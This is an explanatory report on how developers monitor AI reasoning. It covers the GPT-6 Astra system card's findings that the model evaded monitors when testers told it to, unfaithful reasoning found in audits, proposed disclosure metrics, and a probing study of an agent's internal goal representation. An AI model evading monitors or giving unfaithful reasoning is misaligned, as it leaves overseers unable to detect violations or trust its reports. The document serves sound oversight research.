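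OpenAI points out that Astra evaded monitors mainly when testers told it to, and that its reasoning showed no sign of hidden codes. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. These findings are somewhat reassuring about Astra's default behaviour, but to the extent that testers rely on written reasoning to find violations, a model that is harder to read will also seem better behaved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

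The other leading developers report smaller changes. Davies and Bearman cite Google DeepMind's assessment that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's past models, though its reasoning remains legible and informative. The model's ability to control that reasoning is no higher than an earlier model's after accounting for length. Anthropic found a slight increase in this ability in Claude Mythos 5.1 with the most effective prompt. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though less in more powerful models.

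These reports are hard to compare because the developers use different tests. Davies and Bearman recommend that every developer disclose five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design
- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithful it is
- how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor
- how much the reasoning improves on watching actions alone

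As of October 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported all five, but at least one of them had reported each.

Disclosure could also affect whether developers accept slower or less capable models in exchange for readability. A developer may hesitate if its competitors won't do the same, and shared figures would let it check whether they had. But OpenAI published Astra's poor results and released it anyway, so disclosure alone may not be enough to persuade developers.

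### Comparing behaviour with what is inside

Researchers can also look for an agent's goal in its internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* takes this approach with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model. The agent received a text map of a grid, from 7 to 15 squares wide, and moved one square at a time towards a marked goal. The researchers trained a small program, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the agent's internal activity. The probe identified around 70 per cent of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position.

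This helped them interpret the agent's mistakes. Of the moves that were bad on the real map, 58 per cent were good on the reconstructed map. An observer who saw only the behaviour might have concluded that the agent wasn't trying to reach the goal, when it may have been heading for where it thought the goal was.

This figure should be treated with some caution because the agent's moves overall fitted the real map slightly better than the reconstructed one (about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent). Also, two of the four directions on an open grid often lead towards the goal, so some bad moves would look sensible on an inaccurate map by chance.

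The researchers also placed a key on the grid. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the agent always fetched it. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves went towards the key. By the usual test of means and ends, this suggests that the agent wanted the key for its own sake. The researchers suggest instead that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

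The best time to probe the agent depends on what the observer wants to know. The first probe recovered 75 per cent of the map before the agent wrote its reasoning and 60 per cent afterwards. A second probe, which predicted the agent's next move, improved from 42 to 66 per cent. The agent seemed to shift from representing the whole scene to representing its next move.

Reading internal activity in this way doesn't require the agent to take a longer path or write more, so the observer does the extra work. But the information a probe reads may not drive the agent's choices. When the researchers altered the internal activity to suggest that the agent or the goal was somewhere else, the agent's choices changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once. The researchers had also trained the probe to find a goal square they had marked themselves, so it could not have found a goal they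 hadn't thought to include.
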